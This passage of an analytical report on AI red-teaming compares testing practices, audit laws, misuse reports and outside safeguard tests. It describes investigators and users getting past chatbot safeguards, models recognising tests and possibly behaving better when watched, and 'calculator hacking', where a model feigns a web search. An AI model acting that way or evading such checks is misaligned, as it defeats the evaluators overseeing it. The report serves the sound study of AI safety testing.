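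American law appears to have no equivalent scheme. Federal law prohibits producing or possessing child sexual abuse images, including altered pictures that make an identifiable child appear to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Someone accused of possession has a defence if they held fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This may help a person who comes across an image by accident, but it is of little use to a red team, which would need many attempts to measure an attack success rate and would lose the defence once three attempts had succeeded.

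### Testing without making the image

Developers can learn something about the risk without producing anything illegal. They can start by comparing the training data with lists of digital fingerprints that child-protection organisations keep for known abuse images. A match is a reason to remove the image and to suspect that the model can generate abuse images. But the lists cover only images that someone has already found and reported, so the absence of matches can't rule out that ability. A model that has learned what children look like and what adult nudity looks like may also be able to combine the two.

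Another approach is to test those two abilities separately. Testers check whether the editor will sexualise photographs of consenting adults, and whether it will make harmless changes to photographs of children, such as adding a hat. If it does both, the developer should assume that it can produce abuse images unless something stops it. This is a cautious assumption, but the tests can't measure how well the protections for children work. For example, a filter might block every picture of a six-year-old and still mistake a 16-year-old for an adult.

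Developers can also switch off the image generator, send forbidden requests to the filter in front of it, and record which ones would have got through. Because this produces no pictures, testers can run thousands of attempts. However, this method will miss requests that look harmless in writing and become abusive only when the model applies them to a particular photograph. The companies themselves say that some of Grok's users got past its safeguards with requests of this kind.

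## How the cases compare with standard red-teaming

Standard red-teaming is suited to running thousands of forbidden requests through Grok's filter. It is fast, easy to repeat and easy to keep secret. Testing with outsiders is slower and harder to keep secret, but they know things that the staff don't. Whether their knowledge affects a release depends on who invites them, who decides what counts as harm, and who can hold the product back.

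Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, want teams to record details like these for every exercise, because people use "red-teaming" to mean very different activities. The cases differ on almost all of these details.

| Case | Who chose the testers | Who defined harm | What they measured | Before release? | Who could delay release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside red-teamers | OpenAI | OpenAI, with additions from testers | Types of failure | Mostly | OpenAI |
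| STAR | Google DeepMind's researchers | The researchers wrote the rules and raters interpreted them | Share of dialogues that broke a rule | Not reported | Not reported |
| Singapore challenge | IMDA and its partners | Experts from nine countries | Answers that annotators accepted as biased | No | Nobody |
| Biology tests of Claude Mythos | Anthropic | Anthropic, with specialists' advice | Errors in plans and experts' ratings | Yes | Anthropic |
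| Hacking tests of Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic and government institutes | Mainly Anthropic | Completed attacks and ways past the filters | Yes, and afterwards | Anthropic; the US government later suspended it |
| ChatGPT and people in distress | OpenAI | OpenAI, with clinicians | Share of undesired answers | No, though later models had similar tests | OpenAI |
| Grok's image editor | Journalists and researchers, on their own initiative | xAI at first, then outsiders | Sexualised images | No | xAI |

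In none of these cases could the people at risk stop a release themselves.

### What each approach does better

Ofcom estimated the staffing for a fictional exercise in which a social media company checks whether its new chatbot will show children content that promotes eating disorders. Even with software writing most of the 10,000 requests and sorting the answers, the exercise would take 12 people a total of 143 working days. Doing everything by hand takes far longer. Anthropic once needed 324 crowdworkers and eight months to collect nearly 40,000 attacks. People also tire, and one of Ofcom's interviewees said that red-teamers often reach saturation after 20 hours of reviewing content.

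An automated test stays the same each time, but Ofcom warns that when people improvise, even two exercises at the same company are hard to compare. Fewer people also learn about successful attacks in standard red-teaming, which matters most in hacking and biology, where the attack itself can be dangerous.

A varied group of testers can identify harms that a fixed test omits, and they may judge the results differently, as STAR's raters did when hate speech targeted their own group. Outsiders can help even without expertise in AI. When the social media company Snap paid hackers to attack its AI features, many knew little about the technology but got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

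A developer can get some of this variety by hiring contractors. ActiveFence, a safety company, had specialists in areas such as child safety, suicide and hate speech write over 20,000 requests in seven languages. Its Bengali-language testers knew the phrases that Bangladeshi nationalists use against Hindus, which an English-speaking engineer would be unlikely to think of. Such contractors bring other viewpoints into standard red-teaming, but the client still decides which harms they look for and what to do with their findings.

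### How instructions change the result

A developer has to give two groups of testers the same instructions to compare them fairly, because wording alone can change what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people and 190 on software. Some instructions covered any bad behavior, while others covered a single risk divided into subcategories. Some didn't define what would count as harmful.

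The researchers took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set to target one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker then wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five open-weight models, totalling 22,500 attacks. The researchers removed failed responses, which left 20,812, and another AI model judged which attacks had succeeded.

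| How precisely the instructions named the harm | Harm to autonomy | Physical harm | Psychological harm | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Subcategory | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| One specific harm | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |

Overall, attacks succeeded more often with very broad or very specific instructions than with moderately specific ones. But the advantage of very specific instructions came entirely from attacks aimed at psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more precise. On GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded model, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with narrower ones. Developers probably guard most carefully against the best-known dangers, so a precise instruction can direct an attacker to where the model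 is best defended.

Each kind of harm had only one specific target, so the high figure for psychological harm may reflect how poorly models resist that one request. Another target might have changed the pattern.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples (21.7%) than when they didn't (14.4%). They succeeded less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Success rates were higher with short (18.0%) and long (19.2%) instructions than with medium-length ones (14.9%).

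These differences are weaker evidence than the ones in the table because the researchers observed them instead of assigning them. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differed in many other ways. The main patterns did reappear when the researchers used a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

All the attackers were AI models, so the study is only indirect evidence about human testers. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger a model's trained refusals. A person has no such training and might use the same definition to search more effectively.

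The finding that instructions affect attack success probably does apply to people. The kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as the choice of target model (1.31). A low attack success rate may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the model's safety. People from an affected group who join after someone else has written the instructions have missed a chance to influence the result.

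### How the choice of judge changes the score

After the attacks, someone has to decide which ones worked. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the software that scored the answers.

The researchers then had eight automated evaluators score identical answers from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. For one type of attack, a human annotator also labelled all 1,040 answers. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and model. The eight evaluators agreed on 928 answers, nearly all of them harmless. But they disagreed on the other 112, including 39 of the 48 that the annotator considered harmful.

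The choice of evaluator could change which model looked safer. One classifier gave Llama 2 a success rate of 4.4% and Llama 3 a rate of 1.9%. Another put Llama 2 at 3.5% and Llama 3 at 7.7%. The annotator found almost no difference, with 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

The classifier that favoured Llama 3 missed 14 of Llama 3's harmful answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The one that favoured Llama 2 often counted Llama 3's refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs or weapons. After the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made, chance could explain the gap between the two models under the first classifier but not under the second.

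The annotator was one of the researchers, and other people might have labelled some answers differently. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country. A developer could check its automated judge against ratings from several groups to learn whose objections the judge tends to miss.

### When stakeholders disagree

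A developer can fix a classifier that mistakes refusals for harm. But people may still disagree about an answer they all understand correctly, and then the developer needs a rule for combining their verdicts.

Suppose a chain of pharmacies plans a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, including slimming drugs. Pharmacists, ordinary customers and people who have recovered from an eating disorder each judge the same 200 answers. The company will not launch if more than 5% of the answers (10 of the 200) are harmful. The pharmacists and the customers object to the same four answers. The people who have recovered object to those four and to 16 others, all about slimming.

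| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average the three groups' scores | (2% + 2% + 10%) / 3 = 4.7% | Launch |
| Ask arbitrators to settle the 16 disputes; they uphold eight objections | (4 + 8) / 200 = 6% | Wait |
| Give the affected group a veto | 10% | Wait |
| Keep separate scores for each group and topic | 2%, 2% and 10%, with the whole gap on slimming | Launch without advice on slimming |

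Averaging takes little effort, and it works well when the groups are trying to measure the same thing and make random errors. Here it hides the fact that the people most likely to be hurt consistently object. The company could also improve its score by inviting more people who aren't at risk. Adding a fourth group that objected to only 2% of the answers would lower the average to 4% without any change to the chatbot.

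Arbitration makes someone read the disputed answers and the reasons for each objection. STAR used a version of it, with a third rater for serious disagreements. But the arbitrators can decide the outcome. If they had upheld six objections instead of eight, the chatbot would have met the limit exactly and the company could have launched it. So a company that picks its own arbitrators keeps much of the control over the launch that it appears to give up.

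The argument for a veto is that people who would bear a harm shouldn't be outvoted by people who wouldn't. But a few dozen testers can't speak for everyone who has had an eating disorder. A veto can also hurt another vulnerable group, customers whose doctors prescribed them a slimming drug and who may need clear advice about side effects. The recovered testers would be poor judges of that advice, and might miss a wrong dose that a pharmacist would spot at once.

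Separate scores preserve the most information, and in this example they let the company see that it can remove the problem without abandoning the product. But a company can emphasise whichever score it likes. It can avoid this by setting a limit for each group before anyone sees the results, which seems the best rule for most harms. A veto makes more sense for a harm, such as a slur, that falls mainly on one group and that its members recognise best.

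### The "security theater" criticism

None of these rules helps if the company has already decided to launch. Feffer and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises on models that included GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. They argue that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater", meaning a display that reassures people without protecting them.

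Their explanation is that an internal team will probably never recommend blocking a launch its employer wants, while an outside team that might recommend it often has no power to enforce it. Companies also reported so little about their fixes that outsiders often couldn't tell whether they had dealt with the problems. Adding more kinds of testers could make this worse, because a company that has consulted doctors, hackers and minority groups looks more responsible than one that tested alone, even if it ignores everything they say.

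Cancelled releases are arguably a crude measure of red-teaming's success. If testers find a flaw and the developer repairs it, as OpenAI did with DALL-E's defenses against sexual images, launching may be the right decision. Feffer and colleagues also found that every exercise revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want red-teaming to continue alongside other tests, with clearer goals and someone accountable for acting on the results.

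Another reply is that tests do sometimes lead companies to restrict releases. Ofcom points out that OpenAI limited access to Voice Engine, a synthetic speech tool, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse. Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos is a more recent example. The criticism is therefore weaker now for severe misuse, but it still has force for harms to individual users, since OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users in April 2025 despite some testers' doubts.

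### What practitioners describe

Interviews with people who do this work support the criticism. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked on red-teaming or closely related tasks. Eleven said red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, when any serious finding would mean expensive changes. One described a manager who hinted on the fifth day of testing that the "blue team", the staff defending the system, needed to win.

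Another participant's team found a way into a weather prediction system and could pause its sensors. The defenders could not fix the flaw. Managers had been amused by the team's earlier fake weather warnings and even considered using them for publicity, but once they understood the problem, they were furious and told the testers to stop.

Some companies tested only what regulators might check. One outside expert received a government list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and tried to make a chatbot repeat them. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would notice only the worst.

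Few participants used research on the product's intended users. When Ren and colleagues asked participants whom they were protecting, the answers were vague and inconsistent. Experts couldn't always supply this knowledge. For an AI therapy product, psychologists recommended standard questionnaires but didn't foresee how people would react to receiving them from an AI. Users were often confused or dissatisfied, and the company had to shorten the questionnaires.

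The sample was small and was recruited partly through participants' own contacts, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. It can't show how common such pressure is in China, let alone at OpenAI or Anthropic. Some participants also described better practice. For example, the therapy company arranged for counsellors to contact users who became distressed while helping with its tests.

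*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* studies a different group, 22 people who create or reuse collections of attacks. Fifteen were PhD students, so the answers describe academic research better than company practice. None had done red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science, though one suggested that scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to some harms.

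One participant's team asked people about stigmas and consulted published research, but kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the researchers and to people living in the United States. Consultation like this becomes tokenism, because people outside the team contribute their knowledge but the team decides whether their experience is believable.

A simple test for tokenism is to ask what would happen if the consulted group found a serious problem the day before launch. If nobody would have to respond, the group's role is mostly token. The group doesn't necessarily need a veto. OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some of the outside advice it received on gpt-oss, so the advisers could at least challenge those reasons.

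### What the rules require

Rules on outside assessment could force companies to respond, but the current ones vary in strength. In Europe, developers can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* reports that the code requires an independent assessment in certain situations, and argues that the current arrangements are unsustainable. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office and member states to support assessors with grants and competitions. Public money would make assessors less dependent on the companies they examine.

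The American approach is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

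On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed that each company would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the agreement as "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) puts the deadlines for control standards and board reviews in January, so the companies are due to hire auditors before they have to settle the standards.

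The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, favors flexibility and suggests that developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. In one kind of assessment it describes, assessors check how the developer carried out its own tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. This can expose careless work but may miss a harm that the developer never tested for. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed every procedure for an image editor even if none of them covered strangers' holiday photos.

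*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns about this kind of gap. CDT, an American digital rights nonprofit, fears that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. In an earlier report, CDT (2025) pointed out that testing against defined standards can trigger required repairs or decide whether a product may enter the market.

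*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the advocacy group Fathom, recommends a division that could widen the gap. Verification would be mandatory for catastrophic risks such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and voluntary for harms to people and property. Fathom argues that market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance would persuade companies to take part. Compulsion is easier to justify when thousands could die, but this division would make verification voluntary for most of the harms that affected people are best placed to judge, including discrimination, sexual deepfakes and bad advice in a crisis. xAI's record with Grok suggests that some companies wouldn't volunteer.

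### A programme for the pharmacy chatbot

The pharmacy chain doesn't have to wait for better rules. It could start from Ofcom's staffing estimate, in which the specialist in the harm accounts for 33 of the 143 working days. If the chain used a pharmacist in that role and added two more viewpoints for 33 days each, the total would rise to 209 days, or 46% more. In return, it would get a test that reflects more than one idea of harm. The work could proceed as follows:

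1. Staff list the possible harms, using complaints from the chain's shops as well as threat models. A charity for people with eating disorders and a group of older patients add to the list before anyone writes the instructions.

2. The company decides who will do what. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a matrix for this, which sets out each stakeholder's responsibilities at every stage. One senior pharmacist, who doesn't report to the product's manager, receives the power to delay the launch. The company also sets a limit for each group's score now, while nobody knows the results.

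3. The charity and the patients' group choose their own testers, and the company pays them and offers support. Contractors play the attackers, who try to obtain other customers' records or advice on misusing medicines.

4. Testers begin with broad instructions and later receive specific ones for the harms that worry the company most. Some get worked examples and some don't, since evidence from AI attackers is a weak guide to what helps people. The raters get written definitions of harm, and the company keeps every version of the instructions with the results.

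5. Engineers turn each confirmed failure into an automated test and run it after every change. They check the software that scores the answers against a sample that all three groups have rated, and look for objections that it regularly misses.

6. The company answers each serious finding in writing. It can fix the problem, remove the feature or accept the risk, but it has to give a reason. The testers who found a problem try the repaired version themselves, and the senior pharmacist then decides whether the launch can go ahead.

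7. The chatbot opens in a few shops, without advice on slimming if that score is still over its limit. Before the company adds the topic, the people who have recovered from an eating disorder judge a fresh set of answers, because engineers may have tuned the chatbot to the first 200.

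## Whether testing changes how models are used

Suppose the pharmacy chain's testers find a problem with the chatbot's advice about weight loss, and engineers remove the topic. Customers will receive less of the harmful advice only if the change still works when they ask in their own words. Even then, fewer of them will fall ill only if they don't get the same advice from another chatbot.

Each outcome needs its own kind of evidence.

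| Outcome | Evidence that can show it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More problems found | Two groups judge or attack the same model | STAR's matched raters reported more hate speech than outsiders did |
| A changed model | The same test before and after a fix | Anthropic's new filter for Fable blocked a reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases |
| Fewer harmful answers in use | Samples of real conversations or public posts | OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT gave far fewer undesired answers to people in distress |
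| Less harm in the world | Medical records, crime figures, surveys of victims | The search of hospital records for psychosis linked to chatbots, which was too small to detect a modest improvement |

Developers produce the first two kinds of evidence in the course of their work, and usually only they can see real conversations. Most harm happens where no AI company observes it, and it has many causes. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to authorities, used AI to plan mass shootings. This shows that killers have used AI, but not that they would have killed fewer people without it.

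To show that testing by varied stakeholders reduces misuse, a researcher would have to compare a model those stakeholders tested with a similar model that went through only standard red-teaming. None of the cases, from DALL-E to Grok, allows that comparison.

### How much harm a test might prevent

An invented example shows how the links between testing and harm combine. Suppose 1,000 people each try to use a model for something harmful. The tests cover 400 of these attempts, and the developer acts on everything the testers report. Its safeguards stop 320 of those 400, but 160 of the people they stop succeed with another tool.

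Attempts prevented = 1,000 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 160

The developer could truthfully announce that its safeguards stop 80% of the attacks in its tests, even though up to 840 of the 1,000 people still get what they wanted. The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Figure changed | Prevented if it improves by 10 points | Prevented if it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the tests cover (40%) | 200 | 400 |
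| Findings the developer acts on (100%) | Already at the maximum | 160 |
| Covered attempts that safeguards stop (80%) | 180 | 200 |
| People stopped who don't succeed elsewhere (50%) | 192 | 320 |

Because the formula multiplies the figures, halving any one of them cuts the result to 80. The lowest figure, here coverage, has the most room for improvement, and extra viewpoints are supposed to increase it. A developer that only perfects its filters against attacks it already knows can prevent at most 40 more attempts.

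Switching can cancel much of this benefit. If 90% of the people stopped succeed elsewhere, the original tests prevent only 32 attempts, and tests that covered everything would prevent only 80.

Using varied testers also accounts for only part of the 160. If standard red-teaming alone would have covered 30% of the attempts, it would have prevented 120, so the extra viewpoints account for the other 40.

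The formula treats all attempts as alike. But a determined offender is more likely than someone acting on a whim to get past a filter and to find another tool, and may do more damage than a hundred such people. The formula also leaves out the legitimate users whom the safeguards refuse.

### Predictions checked against real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how well tests before release predict a model's answers afterwards. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. An AI grader checked these answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations. They analysed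 about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

They compared this simulation with a more traditional test, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For problems whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the frequency rose or fell 92% of the time. Predictions based on the difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance.

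Standard red-teaming relies heavily on prompts of this sort. They can show what a determined attacker might get out of a model, but a better score on them is weak evidence of better behavior in everyday use. The finding gives some support to OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to trust a trial with users over worse results on simulated conversations about self-harm, although that trial may have been too small.

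The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think engineers can fix.

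Another weakness of artificial tests, for outside testers as much as for a developer's staff, is that a model may recognise them. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even a varied team could judge it too favourably.

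Simulation uses ordinary users' conversations but not those users' own accounts of what hurt them. The grader checks only for predefined kinds of misbehavior, although a separate automated audit searches for new ones. A developer could improve the process by having affected groups rate some of the simulated answers.

Rare disasters are harder to detect. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. The ChatGPT data also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them.

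Outsiders can use a rougher version of the method without OpenAI's records. The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their predictions of which of two models would do better were correct 63.9% of the time. A patients' group could therefore get a rough idea of how a new model will treat its members. Neither version of the method measures what people do with an answer.

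### What misuse reports can show

Developers' reports on misuse give more direct evidence of actual harm. Anthropic published several in 2025. In November, it disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations, including banks and government agencies. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. The tool's safeguards didn't stop the attacks from starting, whatever testing it had been through.

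Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from a network of fake dating apps to systems for monitoring dissidents. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos model was one of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission.

This does not prove that the restrictions on those models worked. Fable was available to the public for only about two of the months covered, and few organisations had Mythos at all. Anthropic also selected the most notable and novel cases, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Operations that it never noticed are missing.

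The number of reported cases can even move in the opposite direction from misuse. Suppose a company detects 10% of 400 harmful operations one year and 50% of 100 the next. Its reported cases rise from 40 to 50, although misuse has fallen by three quarters. Readers could judge the trend better if companies published how many accounts they examined and applied the same detection method to a random sample every month.

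A failed operation is also hard to interpret. ABC News reports that users in Yemen tried to build missiles with Anthropic's model and didn't succeed. The model's refusals, a suspended account, or the difficulty of building a missile may have stopped them.

Misuse reports are better evidence about what to test next. Anthropic sees a greater risk in attackers using AI at every stage of an operation than in AI producing exploits in large numbers, which it notes is a worry for many commentators. It says using AI throughout could let attackers work faster and reach more targets with fewer resources. A test that only checks whether a model can break into a browser would miss much of this. Someone who investigates real intrusions could point out the stages that the test leaves out.

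OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is also a collection of cases, including romance scams and covert influence campaigns. In a summary, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the company observes that malicious users usually combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. They may also use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. Each developer then sees only part of the operation, and may count it as disrupted after banning accounts that the operators can do without.

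### Outside tests of released models

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok after their release by posing as an attacker. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible information for an attack. Two helped with a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two with attacks on the electricity grid. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

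The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO's investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques and had a plan from each platform in under 12 hours. A person acting on impulse might have given up at the first suspended account, so the test is most informative about people who are prepared to persist.

GAO's concern is that the models assembled existing information into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure how much time the models saved, investigators would need to give a second team the same assignment with only a search engine. Nobody carried out the plans either, and the biology trials showed that people can fail at a task even when a model has explained it correctly.

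GAO tested each platform once and didn't disclose which one produced which plan, according to ABC News. Even if all four platforms were equally easy to get past, four successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 40%. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Repeating the same scenarios would show whether the safeguards now work better, and naming the platforms would give each company a stronger reason to make sure they do.

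Other outside tests have found weak safeguards. The German broadcaster DW reported in July that the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism had sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses and received "genuinely usable" information 32% of the time. By October, three in five models had failed the group's safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

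The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN had testers pose as 13-year-old boys planning violence. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that ten chatbots enabled violence about three quarters of the time on average and discouraged it in 12% of cases.

These percentages make it hard to believe that testing before release had dealt with the problem, though they shouldn't be read as a trend, since the testers used different requests, models and definitions of success. Any developer of a popular chatbot could have thought of a supposed teenager asking about violence, so failure to foresee the risk may not have been the main weakness here. Either the developers hadn't tested for it, they had accepted the results, or their safeguards failed in use, and an outside test can't show which.

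### Where blocked users go

Someone refused by one model can try another. In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming, measured how much six models differ. Its testers sent them 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyber misuse, using 20 tactics to get the models to cooperate. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was intended for attack and specific enough to act on.

| Model | Share of prompts with a violation | Approximate number |
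|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring model, an open-weight release | 44% | 814 |
| Every closed frontier model | Under 16% | Fewer than 296 |
| The two best closed models | Under 1% | 18 or fewer |

Oathout and colleagues, who work for Scale, infer that an attacker will turn to a more permissive model when a cautious one refuses. That is plausible, but they didn't follow any attackers. Scale also has a commercial interest in showing that models differ and that developers need to test them. Even with an answer specific enough to act on, an attacker still has to find a target and get the code to work there to carry out an intrusion.

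For an open-weight model, 44% may be too low, because the test used single prompts and a patient user could retrain the model to refuse less. The gap between the closed models also matters, because someone blocked by the strictest company could switch to another company's chatbot, which may be several times as permissive, without downloading anything.

Educated Guesswork, a site on technology policy, argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical because open models are already good enough for many attacks. It says policy should focus on the consequences of misuse. For hacking, that could mean repairing software sooner, and for sexual deepfakes, helping victims get the pictures removed.

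This argument is strongest for spies and professional criminals, and weaker for the student with the classmate's photo, who may never have heard of an open-weight model. Convenience also matters. Tools for undressing people in photographs already existed, but millions of sexualised images spread when people could make them with Grok without leaving X. At least some of those users would presumably not have bothered with a tool that took an hour to set up.

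The proportion of people who switch probably varies greatly from one harm to another, so a single figure such as the 50% in the calculation could be badly wrong for any particular case. To measure it, researchers would have to follow people from one product to the next, because a developer's own records end when the user leaves.

### When the law requires an audit

A legal requirement to test should at least get more products examined. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary, and notify applicants.

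Few employers appear to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). Those that published neither weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it lets employers decide whether their software counts as a tool it covers. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, believes the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

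For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting all the audits they could find, 116 in total. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The law may not cover all of that software.

The audits compare groups by an impact ratio:

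Impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (highest selection rate of any group)

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful disparity. But suppose 20 more women applied without stating their sex, and the tool rejected all of them. The women's true selection rate would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing information like this could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

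Local Law 144 sets no threshold that a tool must meet, so an employer can publish a low impact ratio, such as 0.5, and keep using the software unless another law against discrimination prohibits it. Applicants, who have the most at stake, have no part in deciding what the audit measures.

*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The Center for Democracy and Technology has criticized the law as too narrow, which is consistent with the small number of published audits. But the three studies examined audits and the people who work with them, so they can't show whether some employers quietly dropped a biased tool.

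Some employers have also made this harder to find out by replacing last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the public record of any change. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive and a standard format for the audits. Both would also help with AI models, whose developers could otherwise replace embarrassing test results with newer, more flattering ones.

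### Studies that could isolate an effect

A developer could find out whether extra viewpoints improve a model without giving the public a worse one. Two teams with equal budgets would test copies of the same unreleased model. One team would consist of staff and contractors, and the other would also include affected people and suitable experts. Engineers would then repair each copy using the report on it, without knowing which team had written the report.

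The developer could simulate a release of both copies, as Williams and colleagues did, and ask several groups of raters to compare the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. One unusually talented tester might account for any difference, so the experiment would need several pairs of teams. It would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, or the more cautious copy would win just by refusing more often.

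Another experiment could measure switching. The Frontier Model Forum notes that threat simulations can help evaluate whether proposed safeguards are adequate. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers an unprotected model, a protected one or neither, and give them a proxy task like those in the biology trials. All volunteers could also use any other tool, including open-weight models. If those with the protected model did as well as those with the unprotected one, researchers could check their activity records to see whether they had bypassed the safeguards or switched to other tools. However, paid volunteers may give up sooner than people with a real motive, or keep going because they are paid.

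Measuring harm itself requires real users. In a staggered release, a new safeguard would reach a random half of accounts in January and the rest in March, and researchers would compare the two halves in February. People with accounts in both halves would make the comparison less accurate. Introducing the safeguard country by country would reduce this problem, but there are few countries to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

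Such a study would have to be huge. In the invented example, the extra viewpoints raised prevented attempts from 120 to 160 per 1,000. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 1,200 harmful attempts in each group. If one user in 10,000 makes such an attempt, each group would need 12 million users. Researchers would also somehow have to learn what happened to the people whom the safeguards stopped.

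A company can justify assigning safeguards at random only while experts don't know which version is better for people. They may not know, for example, whether a warm reply or a more reserved one helps a lonely user more. But switching off a filter against sexual images of children for 12 million accounts to measure its effect would be indefensible, because experts already know it should stay on. Removing a safeguard against biological weapons would be indefensible too. An independent board should be able to stop any trial early if one group is clearly coming to more harm.

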